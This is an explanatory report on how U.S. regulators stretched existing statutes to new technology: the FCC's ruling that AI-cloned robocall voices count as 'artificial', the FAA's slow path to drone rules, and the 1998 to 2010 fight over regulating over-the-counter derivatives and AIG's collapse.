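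Officials who think a harm is uncontrolled can blame weak enforcement, a mistaken interpretation of existing law, or the law itself. Blaming the interpretation is tempting because a new reading needs no votes in Congress. Opponents reply that the officials want a new law and cannot get one. Wallach argues that when a statute's text and purpose don't settle the question, judges ask whether Congress can deal with the problem. They tend to reject a novel reading that would displace a working legislative process, but are more willing to accept one as second best if Congress seems stuck.

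The radio and e-cigarette cases fit this account. The House had passed a radio bill a month before the *Zenith* ruling, and Congress had legislated on tobacco the year before *Sottera*. The D.C. Circuit remarked that Congress could move e-cigarettes back under drug law if it wished. However, the *Zenith* judge did not mention the pending bill, and the rule that courts read criminal statutes narrowly is enough to explain his decision.

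An agency can also damage its own case by asking for a new law. Wallach cites a 1954 dispute over broadcast give-away shows. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the Federal Radio Commission in 1934, asked Congress to change the law to let it stop the shows. When that failed, it tried to stop them under an existing ban on broadcasting lotteries. The broadcasters pointed out that it had first asked Congress for the power, and the Supreme Court held that the commission had gone beyond interpreting the law.

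Since then the Court has made ambitious readings harder to defend. In *Brown & Williamson* it doubted that Congress would hand an agency a decision of "such economic and political significance" so cryptically. This idea grew into the major questions doctrine, which the Court named and applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In that case the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to make power companies shift away from coal, and that a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act did not give it.

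The doctrine is in tension with Wallach's account. On that account, congressional deadlock over climate change helped the case for regulation in 2007. Fifteen years later, the majority in *West Virginia* noted that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programmes, and treated this as a reason to doubt the agency's power.

### Whether an AI-generated voice is "artificial"

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has consented. Congress did not define either adjective. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC, which had already asked for comments on AI and robocalls, ruled a few weeks later.

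In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the commission decided that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. It relied on its 2020 ruling that the Act covers "soundboard" calls even though a human agent presses buttons to play the recorded clips, and it saw no reason to treat software that imitates a live agent differently. It also cited a 2023 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that described artificial voices as including those produced by AI. Attorneys general from 26 states supported the reading, and no commenter opposed it.

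The FCC's press release said the ruling made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, explained more accurately that such calls are legal if the caller follows the existing restrictions. The caller must get consent, identify itself and, in a sales call, offer a way to opt out. A criminal pretending to be someone's kidnapped child will do none of these things, so for the worst calls the ruling mainly adds a penalty. In September 2024 the FCC proposed further rules, including a duty to tell people when a call uses AI.

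The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million under a different statute, which forbids callers from faking their phone number, so the calls did not test the new reading.

The ruling has since lost some of its legal force. The Hobbs Act requires challenges to many FCC orders to be filed directly in the federal appeals courts within 60 days. Many trial judges had concluded that they must follow any FCC order that survived this process, even if they disagreed with it. This obligation was separate from *Chevron* deference, so overturning *Chevron* did not remove it.

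The Supreme Court removed it on June 20, 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about the same 1991 statute. A chiropractic clinic had sued over unwanted fax advertisements. During the suit, the FCC declared that the junk-fax ban did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial judge followed the order and narrowed the case. The justices held, six to three, that the judge should have interpreted the statute himself, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Brett Kavanaugh, who had been on the *Sottera* panel fifteen years earlier, wrote the opinion.

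The AI-voice ruling is therefore still the FCC's official position, and the agency can rely on it when it brings its own cases. But when someone sues a company over an AI-generated call, the trial judge can disagree with the ruling. Some judges have already rejected the FCC's long-held view that a text message is a call. Within months of *McLaughlin*, federal trial judges in Illinois and Florida held that a text is not a "telephone call" under a different part of the 1991 Act, which lets people sue over unwanted telemarketing, while a judge in Oregon held that it is.

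The AI-voice reading should do better, because "artificial" ordinarily describes a voice that software generates. A company whose AI agent holds a real conversation might argue that Congress was thinking of machines that recite a message and cannot answer questions. But the statute's wording has no such limit, and synthetic speech was already known in 1991. The judgment that the statute covers AI voices has a good chance of holding, but it cannot get a final score before 2034.

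### The odds after *Loper Bright*

The best evidence on how much deference helped agencies predates the Supreme Court's decision to end it. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), Barnett and Walker examined eleven years of federal appeals court rulings on agencies' readings of statutes. Agencies won 77 per cent of the time when judges applied *Chevron*, 56 per cent under the weaker *Skidmore* standard, and 39 per cent when judges decided the question afresh. If deference explained the whole difference, losing *Chevron* would cut an agency's win rate from about three in four to roughly half or less.

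The true drop is probably smaller. Judges chose which standard to apply, and they may have been more willing to apply *Chevron* when the agency already had a decent argument. Agencies can also respond to the new rule by bringing only their stronger readings to court. And agencies could lose even under *Chevron*, as the FDA did in both of its nicotine cases.

But the change especially disadvantages agencies that apply old statutes to new technology. In *Loper Bright* the Court said that an agency's view deserves most respect if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has held it consistently since. An agency can rarely meet that standard for a technology that did not exist when Congress wrote the law. The FDA's 1996 position on cigarettes would have earned little respect under this standard, because it came decades after the statute and reversed the agency's earlier view.

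*Loper Bright* left an important exception for statutes that expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to decide what is "reasonable" or "appropriate". Courts then check only that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion and acted sensibly. The two radio statutes show how much such wording can matter. The 1912 Act consisted largely of specific rules for the radio of its day, and broadcasting made them outdated within a few years. The 1927 Act told a commission to serve the public interest, and Congress carried that standard into the Communications Act of 1934. In 1943 the Supreme Court relied on that standard, along with a clause about stations that broadcast the same programme, to uphold FCC limits on contracts between radio networks and local stations.

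An open standard is less dependable when an agency uses it to claim a very large power, because the major questions doctrine then requires clearer statutory text. The FCC's reading of "artificial" is a modest claim about an ordinary word. An agency would be making a much bigger claim, and would need much clearer text, if it used a general phrase in an old statute to decide which AI models a company may release.

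## Whether the old duties fit: civilian drones in the United States

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 clearly covers drones, because it defined an aircraft as any flying contrivance "now known or hereafter invented". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still took more than nine years, from 2007 to 2016, to write rules that operators of small commercial drones could follow.

### The 2007 notice

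In February 2007 the FAA published a policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*, that barred anyone from flying a drone without specific authority. Government bodies needed a certificate for their operations, and businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for any other aircraft. Hobbyists could rely on a voluntary 1981 circular on model aircraft. Some businesses had also been flying under that circular, and the FAA told them it did not apply to them.

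The notice counts as an adequacy judgment because the FAA proposed to govern commercial drones with its existing certificates. But these gave businesses almost no legal way to fly. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for civil drones. It had granted five, and drones flown under them could not be used for paid work.

In the same notice, FAA officials wrote that drones still needed regulatory standards, and they suggested a separate category for those that were small, slow and within the operator's sight. The rule the agency eventually issued is close to this. The FAA set up a committee to work on such a rule in 2008, and former FAA executives said drafts went back to the early 2000s, according to the trade publication AIN's *FAA Issues Part 107 Final Regulation Commercial Drones* (2016).

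### Pirker and the paper aeroplane

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small remote-controlled aeroplane around the University of Virginia to take aerial pictures of the campus for a client. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on the pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency sought a $10,000 penalty under a regulation against operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner". AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015) reported that this was the agency's first fine for unsafe drone flying.

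Pirker replied that the regulation did not cover model aircraft. An administrative law judge agreed and dismissed the case in March 2014. The judge noted that the FAA had long treated models separately, and that the agency's reading would subject anyone who threw a paper aeroplane to federal flight rules.

The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reviews such penalties as well as investigating crashes. The board reversed the decision in *Huerta v. Pirker* in November 2014. It agreed that the definition of "aircraft" was very broad but found it clear, with no exception for models or for aircraft without a pilot on board. It added that the FAA already treated unmanned balloons and kites as aircraft, with special rules. The board also deferred to the FAA's reading as reasonable, though the clear text made deference largely unnecessary.

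The board ruled only that the ban on reckless flying applied to Pirker's aircraft, and it ordered a hearing on whether the flight had been reckless. It did not decide whether the FAA could stop a careful flight merely because someone was paying for it, which was the most disputed part of the 2007 policy. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting a violation, so the case never reached a federal court. But Congress had already defined an unmanned aircraft as a type of aircraft in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, which left little doubt that the aviation statute covered drones.

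### Rules that assumed a cockpit

If a drone is an aircraft, federal statutes require its owner to register it, get it an airworthiness certificate and have a certified pilot fly it. The FAA's operating regulations also apply. In the preamble to its 2016 drone rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the agency explained why these requirements did not work for drones.

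The most serious conflict was with a 1968 regulation that requires pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The FAA wrote it to make pilots look out of the window instead of concentrating on their instruments. The agency concluded that a person on the ground could not comply, because the regulation required pilots to see from inside a moving aircraft.

Pilot certificates were a poor match for a different reason. A person flying for pay needed a commercial certificate, which required 250 hours of flight time, a practical test and a medical examination. Most of that training was irrelevant to drones, and it left out hazards that only drones have, such as losing the radio link to the aircraft. Operators therefore had to pay for a qualification that did not make them much safer.

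Small drones had to go through the same airworthiness process as private aircraft, with no allowance for their size. A typical private aircraft weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds at take-off, while a small drone weighs less than 55 pounds and does far less damage if it falls.

Other regulations were impossible to follow literally. An aircraft had to carry its approved flight manual on board and display its airworthiness certificate at the entrance to the cabin or cockpit. An aeroplane flying by day needed enough fuel to continue for half an hour past its destination, but many battery-powered drones could not stay up that long. Aeroplanes generally had to keep at least 500 feet above the ground, whereas small drones were safest well below them.

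### Thousands of exemptions

Section 333 of the 2012 Act let the FAA decide that certain drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate while the agency worked on permanent rules. Businesses could then apply for exemptions from the regulations they could not meet.

In September 2014, more than two and a half years after the Act, the FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and production companies. Reviews at first took as long as 215 days, according to AIN's *IG Faults FAA Oversight Commercial Drone Exemptions* (2016). As the number of applications grew, the FAA brought in contractors, and in April 2015 it began to approve similar requests in batches.

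The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General counted more than 1,200 approvals in *Audit Initiated of FAA's Approval and Oversight Processes for Civil Unmanned Aircraft*, and more than 5,500 by December 2016 in *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). The Transportation Secretary had put the figure at about 7,000 that June, but that counted requests the government had "processed", which may include some it turned down.

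Section 333 did not let the FAA waive the requirement for a pilot's certificate. Even with an exemption, a farmer who wanted to photograph crops for business needed someone qualified to fly a crewed aircraft.

Exemptions are normally for unusual cases, so when an agency grants thousands of similar ones, the rule is probably wrong for the whole class. The FAA acknowledged that the flights it had exempted were much like those its 2016 rule would permit. The law firm Cooley also found, in *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016), that the rule loosened the operating conditions very little. So for two years the agency had been applying something like the new rule to one applicant or batch at a time.

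The share of users who need an exemption is a better measure than the number of exemptions, because a popular technology may produce many exemptions even if the ordinary rules suit most users. Before the new rule took effect, practically every commercial drone operator needed one.

### What Part 107 changed

The new rule, Part 107, took effect on August 29, 2016. It covers most non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Issues Major New Rules Permitting Commercial Use of Drones*, it generally replaced the older provisions on airworthiness, pilots and flight operations for these drones.

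| Subject | Rules for a paid flight in a crewed aircraft | Part 107 as issued in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airworthiness certificate | No certificate, but a check before each flight |
| Pilot | 250 hours of flight time, practical test, medical examination | Written test and security vetting, at about $150 |
| Avoiding collisions | Pilot looks out from the aircraft | Operator or an observer keeps the drone in sight and yields to all other aircraft |
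| Height | Aeroplanes generally at least 500 feet up | At most 400 feet up, or within 400 feet of a structure |
| Documents | Flight manual and certificates on board | Available to the FAA on request |

Part 107 also barred most flights at night, over bystanders or beyond the operator's sight, unless the FAA granted a waiver. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) later allowed four categories of drone to fly over people, the first three based on the injury they might cause.

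Operators took up the new system quickly. By December 2, 2016, about three months after the rule took effect, the FAA had told AIN that it had processed 22,048 applications for the new pilot certificate, roughly four times the number of exemptions it had approved in two years. Requests to depart from the new rule were much rarer. TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process* reported in 2017 that the FAA had received just over 1,000 and granted more than 300.

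The FAA could rewrite its own operating regulations, but it had to rely on section 333 to remove the requirement for an airworthiness certificate, because that requirement was in the statute.

### Registration and Remote ID

Hobbyists raised a separate problem, because the 2012 Act also barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew under a recognised set of safety guidelines. In December 2015, the FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) still extended online registration to recreational drones. More than 570,000 hobbyists had registered within a year.

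John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the registration rule in court. The FAA argued that it had made no new rule for models, because the old statute already required every aircraft to be registered and the agency had chosen not to enforce this against hobbyists. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Taylor v. Huerta* in May 2017 and struck the rule down for model aircraft. Congress restored the rule that December in the annual defence bill, and in 2018 it replaced the exception for models with conditions for recreational flying.

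Police can use registration to identify a drone's owner only if they can read its number, which they can rarely do while it is in the air. The FAA therefore issued a rule in January 2021 that requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position, a system called Remote ID. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, describes the system's limits. The signal uses means such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and FAA officials said they had not designed it to help pilots detect drones. Researchers found that some beacons had enough range for a pilot to steer clear, while others that also met the FAA's standards reached only a fraction as far.

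### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 solved the see-and-avoid problem by having the operator watch the drone. That does not work for a company that wants to deliver packages across a city or inspect a long pipeline. Such companies have to ask the FAA for permission to fly beyond the operator's sight, and by December 2025 the agency had approved more than 1,000 waivers for this, by GAO's count. The FAA was again using individual permissions to regulate an activity that its rules did not fit.

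In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to propose a rule for these flights within four months and to finish it within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA missed the first deadline by about eleven months. It published its proposal, Part 108, on August 7, 2025, which made the final rule due on December 7, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of December 3, the rule had been under review at the White House since July 10.

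The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Part 107 requires a drone to yield to every other aircraft, but the proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft to yield to a drone if the crewed aircraft is not electronically broadcasting its position. The proposal makes exceptions around airports, in the busier kinds of controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. The change would benefit drone companies because their equipment detects aircraft much more easily when those aircraft broadcast.

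But gliders and ultralights may have no electrical system to power the usual transmitter. In 2022 an association of hang glider and paraglider pilots had already told the FAA that its members could not give way to drones, which are faster and hard to see. The new rule might be too hard for glider pilots to follow, as the 1968 rule was for drone operators who could not see other aircraft. The FAA plans to set standards for a cheap portable beacon that any pilot could carry. It reopened public comment on the issue in January 2026.

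### Whether the caution was worth its cost

The FAA calls its approach to drones "phased, incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The argument for going slowly is that drones share the sky with passenger aircraft, and a single collision could kill many people. The accident record so far is good. NTSB officials told GAO in October 2024 that they had investigated 37 domestic drone incidents since 2006, and later said that five of these were mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft. The FAA forecast a commercial fleet of more than a million drones by the end of 2025.

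These figures do not give an accident rate, because they leave out how much drones flew and the NTSB does not investigate every minor crash. The inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA lacked a robust system for tracking drone activity, according to The Robot Report. Even if the record is as good as it looks, it mainly supports Part 107, since most commercial flying took place after 2016. It does not show that the stricter rules before then were necessary. Hobbyists were already allowed to fly similar machines without a pilot's certificate, and being paid to fly a drone does not make it more likely to hit someone.

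Critics say the delay drove research out of the country. The technology writer Larry Downes, in *Fewer, Faster, Smarter*, reports that Amazon waited nearly a year for permission to test delivery drones. By the time permission came in March 2015, the approved model was obsolete and the company was testing newer ones abroad. This is only one company's account, and Amazon had an interest in faster approval. Its home delivery plans also depended largely on flights beyond the operator's sight, which Part 107 would not have allowed without a waiver.

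The FAA's economic analysis is better evidence that waiting was expensive. The agency estimated that Part 107 would bring net benefits of $733 million to $9.0 billion over five years, or roughly $150 million to $1.8 billion a year. Each year of delay probably cost less than that average, because the industry would have started small and exemptions already permitted some of the flights.

Caution is easier to defend for long-distance flights than for low flights within the operator's sight. Nobody has fully solved the problem of detecting other aircraft on long-distance flights, but the FAA had sketched a suitable category for the low flights in 2007 and did not put one into effect until 2016.

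### Scoring the judgment

The FAA's judgment that existing aviation law reached drones has held for more than ten years, and the NTSB and Congress both confirmed that drones are aircraft. *Taylor* does not change this score because the court relied on a special exception for model aircraft and did not question the definition of an aircraft. The FAA's narrower claim that existing law let it register hobbyists' drones did fail, although Congress soon gave it that power.

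The judgment that businesses could use the existing certificates proved wrong, because Part 107 replaced the requirement for them for small drones within ten years. The underlying statute fit better and remains the basis of drone regulation, although Congress had to amend it to let the FAA drop the airworthiness certificate.

The poor fit did harm mainly by preventing useful flights, and the scoring rule is bad at detecting that kind of harm. If the FAA had kept granting exemptions, the old regulations would have stayed in force and few people would have been hurt, so the judgment would have passed on both counts.

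## Whether the regulator can see the risk: over-the-counter derivatives

Drone operators who could not comply with the old rules told the FAA so because they needed exemptions. A company that takes on too much financial risk has no similar reason to tell a regulator, and its own managers may not know that the risk is too high. In 1998 the heads of four American agencies disagreed about whether existing law gave them enough control over a fast-growing market in private financial contracts. Ten years later American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold many of these contracts, needed a federal rescue that grew to about $182 billion.

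### How a swap works

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of oil or a company's ability to repay its debts. Some derivatives trade on exchanges as standard contracts with published prices. The exchange's clearing house stands between buyer and seller and takes on the risk that one of them will not pay.

In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998), Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), told a Senate committee that a private, over-the-counter contract can match a customer's needs more closely than an exchange-traded one, but that each party has to rely on the other to pay.

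Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a variable interest rate and worries that rates will rise. In a simple interest-rate swap, it could agree to pay a bank a fixed 5 per cent on that amount and receive the variable rate in return. If the variable rate is 7 per cent, the bank owes the company the difference, $200,000 for the year. If the rate is 4 per cent, the company owes the bank $100,000. Either way, the company's total interest cost is $500,000.

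The $10 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands, so notional figures greatly overstate what the parties could lose. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put three common types of contract at $28.7 trillion in notional terms but only about $860 billion in market value.

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. Suppose a bank owns $10 million of a company's bonds and pays a seller 1 per cent, or $100,000, a year for protection. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the bank $6 million. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the buyer does not have to own the bonds, so an investor who thinks the company will default can buy the same contract as a bet.

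The seller may also need a lot of cash before the company defaults. If the company looks more likely to default, the price of new protection might rise to 5 per cent a year. The bank then saves $400,000 a year by holding its old contract, which has four years left and is therefore worth up to $1.6 million. Many contracts let the buyer demand roughly that amount as collateral, in case the seller fails to pay. A seller can therefore run out of money while the company is still paying its debts.

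### The dispute of 1998

Congress passed the Commodity Exchange Act in 1936, mainly to prevent manipulation of grain markets and protect small investors. In 1974 it created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and extended the Act to futures on almost anything except onions. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Act generally required people to trade futures on an exchange.

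It was never clear whether a swap was a futures contract. If it was, a private swap was illegal and the losing party might refuse to pay. In 1992 Congress let the CFTC exempt swaps without deciding whether they were futures. The CFTC did so in 1993 for contracts that large or expert parties negotiated individually, but kept its powers against fraud and manipulation.

In May 1998 the CFTC published 75 questions about whether these exemptions still worked, but proposed no new rules. The market had grown quickly since 1993, some swaps had become more standardised, and less experienced customers had begun to use them. Born also pointed to large losses, including those that had bankrupted Orange County, California.

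Several of the questions were about whether the CFTC could see the risk in this market. The agency did not require dealers to hold capital, keep records or file reports. A group of large securities firms voluntarily sent it quarterly reports, but most of the firms listed their 20 biggest exposures without naming the other party. The agency could not have told from these lists whether several firms were relying on the same company to pay them.

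Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt objected before the questions had appeared in the government's official journal. Their *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction. They worried that the review would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. The SEC (1998) added that ordinary swaps were not futures and that nobody had made a convincing case for a new regulatory scheme. A bank regulator, the OCC (1998), told Congress that it saw no need for significant changes.

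Born and her opponents were partly answering different questions. Born asked whether the CFTC's exemptions still suited the market. Her opponents argued that the Commodity Exchange Act was the wrong tool, and that bank and securities supervision, together with market discipline, was enough. Later events tested this second claim about the adequacy of existing oversight.

Greenspan explained the reasoning most fully in *The regulation of OTC derivatives* (1998), his July testimony to a House committee. He said a trader could sometimes buy up a limited grain harvest and force others to pay an inflated price, but nobody could do this with dollars or government bonds, because the supply is practically unlimited. He also said professional traders did not need the protections Congress had written for small investors. They checked each other's finances, took collateral and insisted that dealers have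 a credit rating of A or better. Dealers also had reputations to protect, and bank examiners supervised many of them.

Greenspan expected losses on derivatives to "mushroom" in the next serious downturn, but he testified that he saw "no reason to question the underlying stability of the OTC markets".

The point about manipulation was sound for interest-rate and currency contracts, which made up about 98 per cent of the market at the end of 1998, but it had little bearing on whether a dealer could pay its debts. Born replied six days later that Greenspan had described the Act too narrowly. Congress had amended it repeatedly, and by then it was also meant to limit the risk that one firm's failure would spread to others. She added that financial contracts already made up almost three-quarters of the futures and options traded on exchanges.

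Born also objected to a Treasury proposal to stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps. She warned that no other agency could take emergency action over the contracts that only the CFTC regulated. Congress nevertheless imposed a shorter freeze that autumn, lasting until the end of March 1999. Between her warning and the freeze, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and a group of banks put in $3.6 billion to keep it going. Many of the fund's lenders and trading partners had not known how much it owed others.

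### What GAO had found four years earlier

Congress already had a detailed account of the weaknesses in supervision. GAO (1994) found that 15 major dealers handled much of the American over-the-counter market. Seven were banks, five were securities firms and three were insurers. The securities firms and insurers did this business mostly through affiliates, which are separate companies under the same ownership, and regulators had much less power over these than over banks:

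| Dealer | Regular examinations | Required capital | Reports to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes | Yes | Quarterly totals |
| Securities firm's affiliate | No | No | Quarterly totals, and single exposures above a high threshold |
| Insurer's affiliate | No | No | Only as part of the parent company's accounts |

GAO warned that the sudden failure of one large dealer could endanger the others, and that taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue. State insurance regulators told GAO that their job was to keep insurers solvent, not to oversee affiliates that dealt in derivatives. Officials in one state had the authority to examine such an affiliate, but said they would use it only if the affiliate had already harmed the insurer.

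AIG was the largest of the three insurers, with derivatives contracts totalling $198 billion in notional value. That was less than 2 per cent of the total for all 15 dealers, which helps explain why officials did not treat it as urgent. But the insurers' derivatives business doubled between 1990 and 1992, while the banks' grew by 41 per cent.

In *Financial Derivatives* (1994), GAO recommended that Congress require federal regulation of every major dealer, and that regulators build a central database showing how much each dealer depended on particular trading partners. GAO's online tracker records what happened to these recommendations.

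The regulators collected better data but declined to build a central database, saying that they shared information informally when they needed it and that gathering the data in a useful form would cost too much. The SEC and CFTC called existing assessments of dealers' internal controls adequate, and bank regulators were satisfied with their annual examinations. Congress did not require federal regulation of all major dealers, because six securities firms, none of them an insurer, had agreed to voluntary oversight and there had been no major catastrophe.

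By 1997, securities, futures and insurance firms still typically sold these products through affiliates without direct federal oversight, according to GAO's *OTC Derivatives*. Most customers were satisfied with how dealers treated them, but this is weak evidence that the dealers were safe. A dealer that charges too little for protection can keep its customers satisfied as long as it doesn't have to pay out.

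### The 1999 report and the 2000 Act

In September 1998 the chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees asked the four agency heads to study the market together. Senator Richard Lugar, one of the chairmen, later told a Senate hearing that he had wanted to bring certainty to the market and build a consensus on the government's role. By the time the group reported in November 1999, William Rainer had replaced Born at the CFTC and Lawrence Summers had replaced Rubin at the Treasury.

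The President's Working Group on Financial Markets agreed unanimously on the recommendations in its report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). The group saw "no compelling evidence of problems" with private swaps that would justify regulation under the Act, and it recommended that Congress exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties. It also recommended that Congress protect these swaps from state laws against gambling and "bucket shops", businesses that took bets on prices from the public. However, it recommended regulating any clearing house for swaps, because a clearing house concentrates risk in one place.

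The group noticed the gap that GAO had found. It asked Congress to give regulators access to more information about securities firms' affiliates, although Greenspan declined to endorse this request. It recommended only continued monitoring for dealers owned by insurers and other companies outside bank and securities regulation, reasoning that these dealers had a small share of the market and that their trading partners seemed to be restraining them. The world's 25 largest dealers in 1998 were all banks, securities firms or their affiliates.

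Congress broadly followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* explains. The Act removed most swaps between large or expert parties from the CFTC's control and exempted those swaps from state gambling and bucket-shop laws. The SEC could still act against fraud in swaps based on securities, but it could not require dealers to report those swaps before a problem arose.

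State insurance law might also have given regulators control over credit default swaps, since a swap can do the same job as an insurance policy. In June 2000, in answer to a question, lawyers at New York's insurance department said that a swap was not insurance if it paid the buyer whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss. Eric Dinallo, who later ran the department, told Congress in 2008 that the question had been carefully worded to cover only buyers with nothing to insure. The answer left open whether a swap was insurance when the buyer owned the bonds that the swap covered.

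If New York had treated those swaps as insurance, sellers there would probably have needed a licence and reserves. That might not have prevented the later losses. State officials did regulate the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, which also lost billions of dollars on guarantees of mortgage-related securities.

### AIG

AIG sold its credit default swaps through its unit AIG Financial Products, whose swaps grew from $20 billion in notional value in 2002 to more than $500 billion in 2007. Most covered corporate loans and ordinary mortgages, mainly for European banks that wanted to reduce the capital their regulators required. The dangerous part was about $78 billion of protection on securities backed by pools of other debts, including risky American home loans.

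AIG had the highest credit rating until 2005, so buyers generally did not ask for collateral at the start. The contracts allowed them to demand it later if the securities lost value or rating agencies downgraded AIG. Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion in July 2007. AIG's chief executive and chief financial officer later told investigators that they had not known about these terms until the demands began.

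AIG wrote down the value of these swaps by $11.5 billion in 2007 and $28.6 billion in 2008. On September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, rating agencies downgraded AIG, and it could not meet the resulting demands for cash. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion, and the government recovered the money with a gain of nearly $23 billion.

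Besides the swaps, AIG had trouble in its life insurance companies, which state officials regulated. These companies had lent out bonds and invested the cash they received as security in mortgage-related assets. When borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back, AIG did not have enough. By AIG's own count, $43.7 billion of the federal support in late 2008 went to these borrowers.

By this time, a federal agency had authority over the whole group. AIG had opened a savings bank, which made the Office of Thrift Supervision the parent company's supervisor. But John Reich, who ran that office, told investigators that even in September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's credit default swap obligations were. The office's authority formally closed part of the gap that GAO had described in 1994, but the office did not get or understand the information it needed.

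### New rules for swaps

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which reported in January 2011. Its six-member majority concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis and that the 2000 Act was a key turning point. The majority said credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities by appearing to protect them from default. The swaps also let traders place more bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. AIG could sell so much protection because no rule made it set aside capital in case it had to pay.

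Congress had by then passed the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those based on a single security or loan, or a narrow group of securities. The Act required dealers to register, hold capital and collect collateral, and it moved many standardised swaps into clearing houses. Companies had to report their swaps to data repositories, much as GAO had wanted in 1994. The Act also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and barred states from regulating swaps as insurance.

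The new reports did not immediately make the market visible to regulators. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, an episode traders called the "London Whale". Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said in March 2013 that the agency's staff could not find the London Whale in the data it was receiving. Dealers had reported in different formats, and the CFTC's computers had trouble processing the files.

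### Did the change in the law cause the crisis?

Lynn Stout's *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011) makes the most direct legal argument that the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 helped cause the crisis. For centuries, English and American courts had generally refused to enforce bets on prices unless at least one party was protecting itself against a real risk or expected to deliver the goods. Stout argues that the Act removed what remained of this limit for private derivatives and so made huge speculative bets enforceable. The notional value of credit default swaps grew from less than $1 trillion in 2001 to about $62 trillion at the end of 2007, according to the industry's own figures.

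The timing fits, and the Act might have mattered for credit swaps because a separate part of the old law banned many futures on individual securities. The CFTC could not grant exemptions from that ban. Dealers in credit swaps therefore had more reason than most to worry that a court might declare their contracts illegal, although they were already trading them routinely.

The economist Craig Pirrong and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, dispute that derivatives law was the cause. The old limit was also already weak, which is a problem for Stout's argument. The over-the-counter market had reached $80 trillion in notional value by the end of 1998, and as Born noted that year, federal law already shielded swaps from state gambling and bucket-shop laws if they met the CFTC's exemption.

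The old rule would also have allowed many of AIG's contracts. The European banks that bought most of its protection owned the loans, so they were hedging a real risk. AIG could have ruined itself even by selling only to hedgers, because it promised more than it could pay. Stout's argument is stronger for the additional bets on mortgages, where often neither party owned the underlying securities.

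The commission's four dissenters gave other reasons for doubt. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, observed that large financial firms had also failed in several European countries with different regulation. They put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, bad mortgages and firms that had borrowed too much. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy and noted that the credit default swaps written on Lehman settled within weeks for a net $5.2 billion, without the chain of failures that many had feared.

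These objections weaken the claim that derivatives law caused the whole crisis, but they are less persuasive as a defence of the supervision that Greenspan and the others had relied on. Risky mortgages may have started the losses, but regulators still needed to know that one company had promised to cover so many of them.

### Which parts of the 1998 judgment failed

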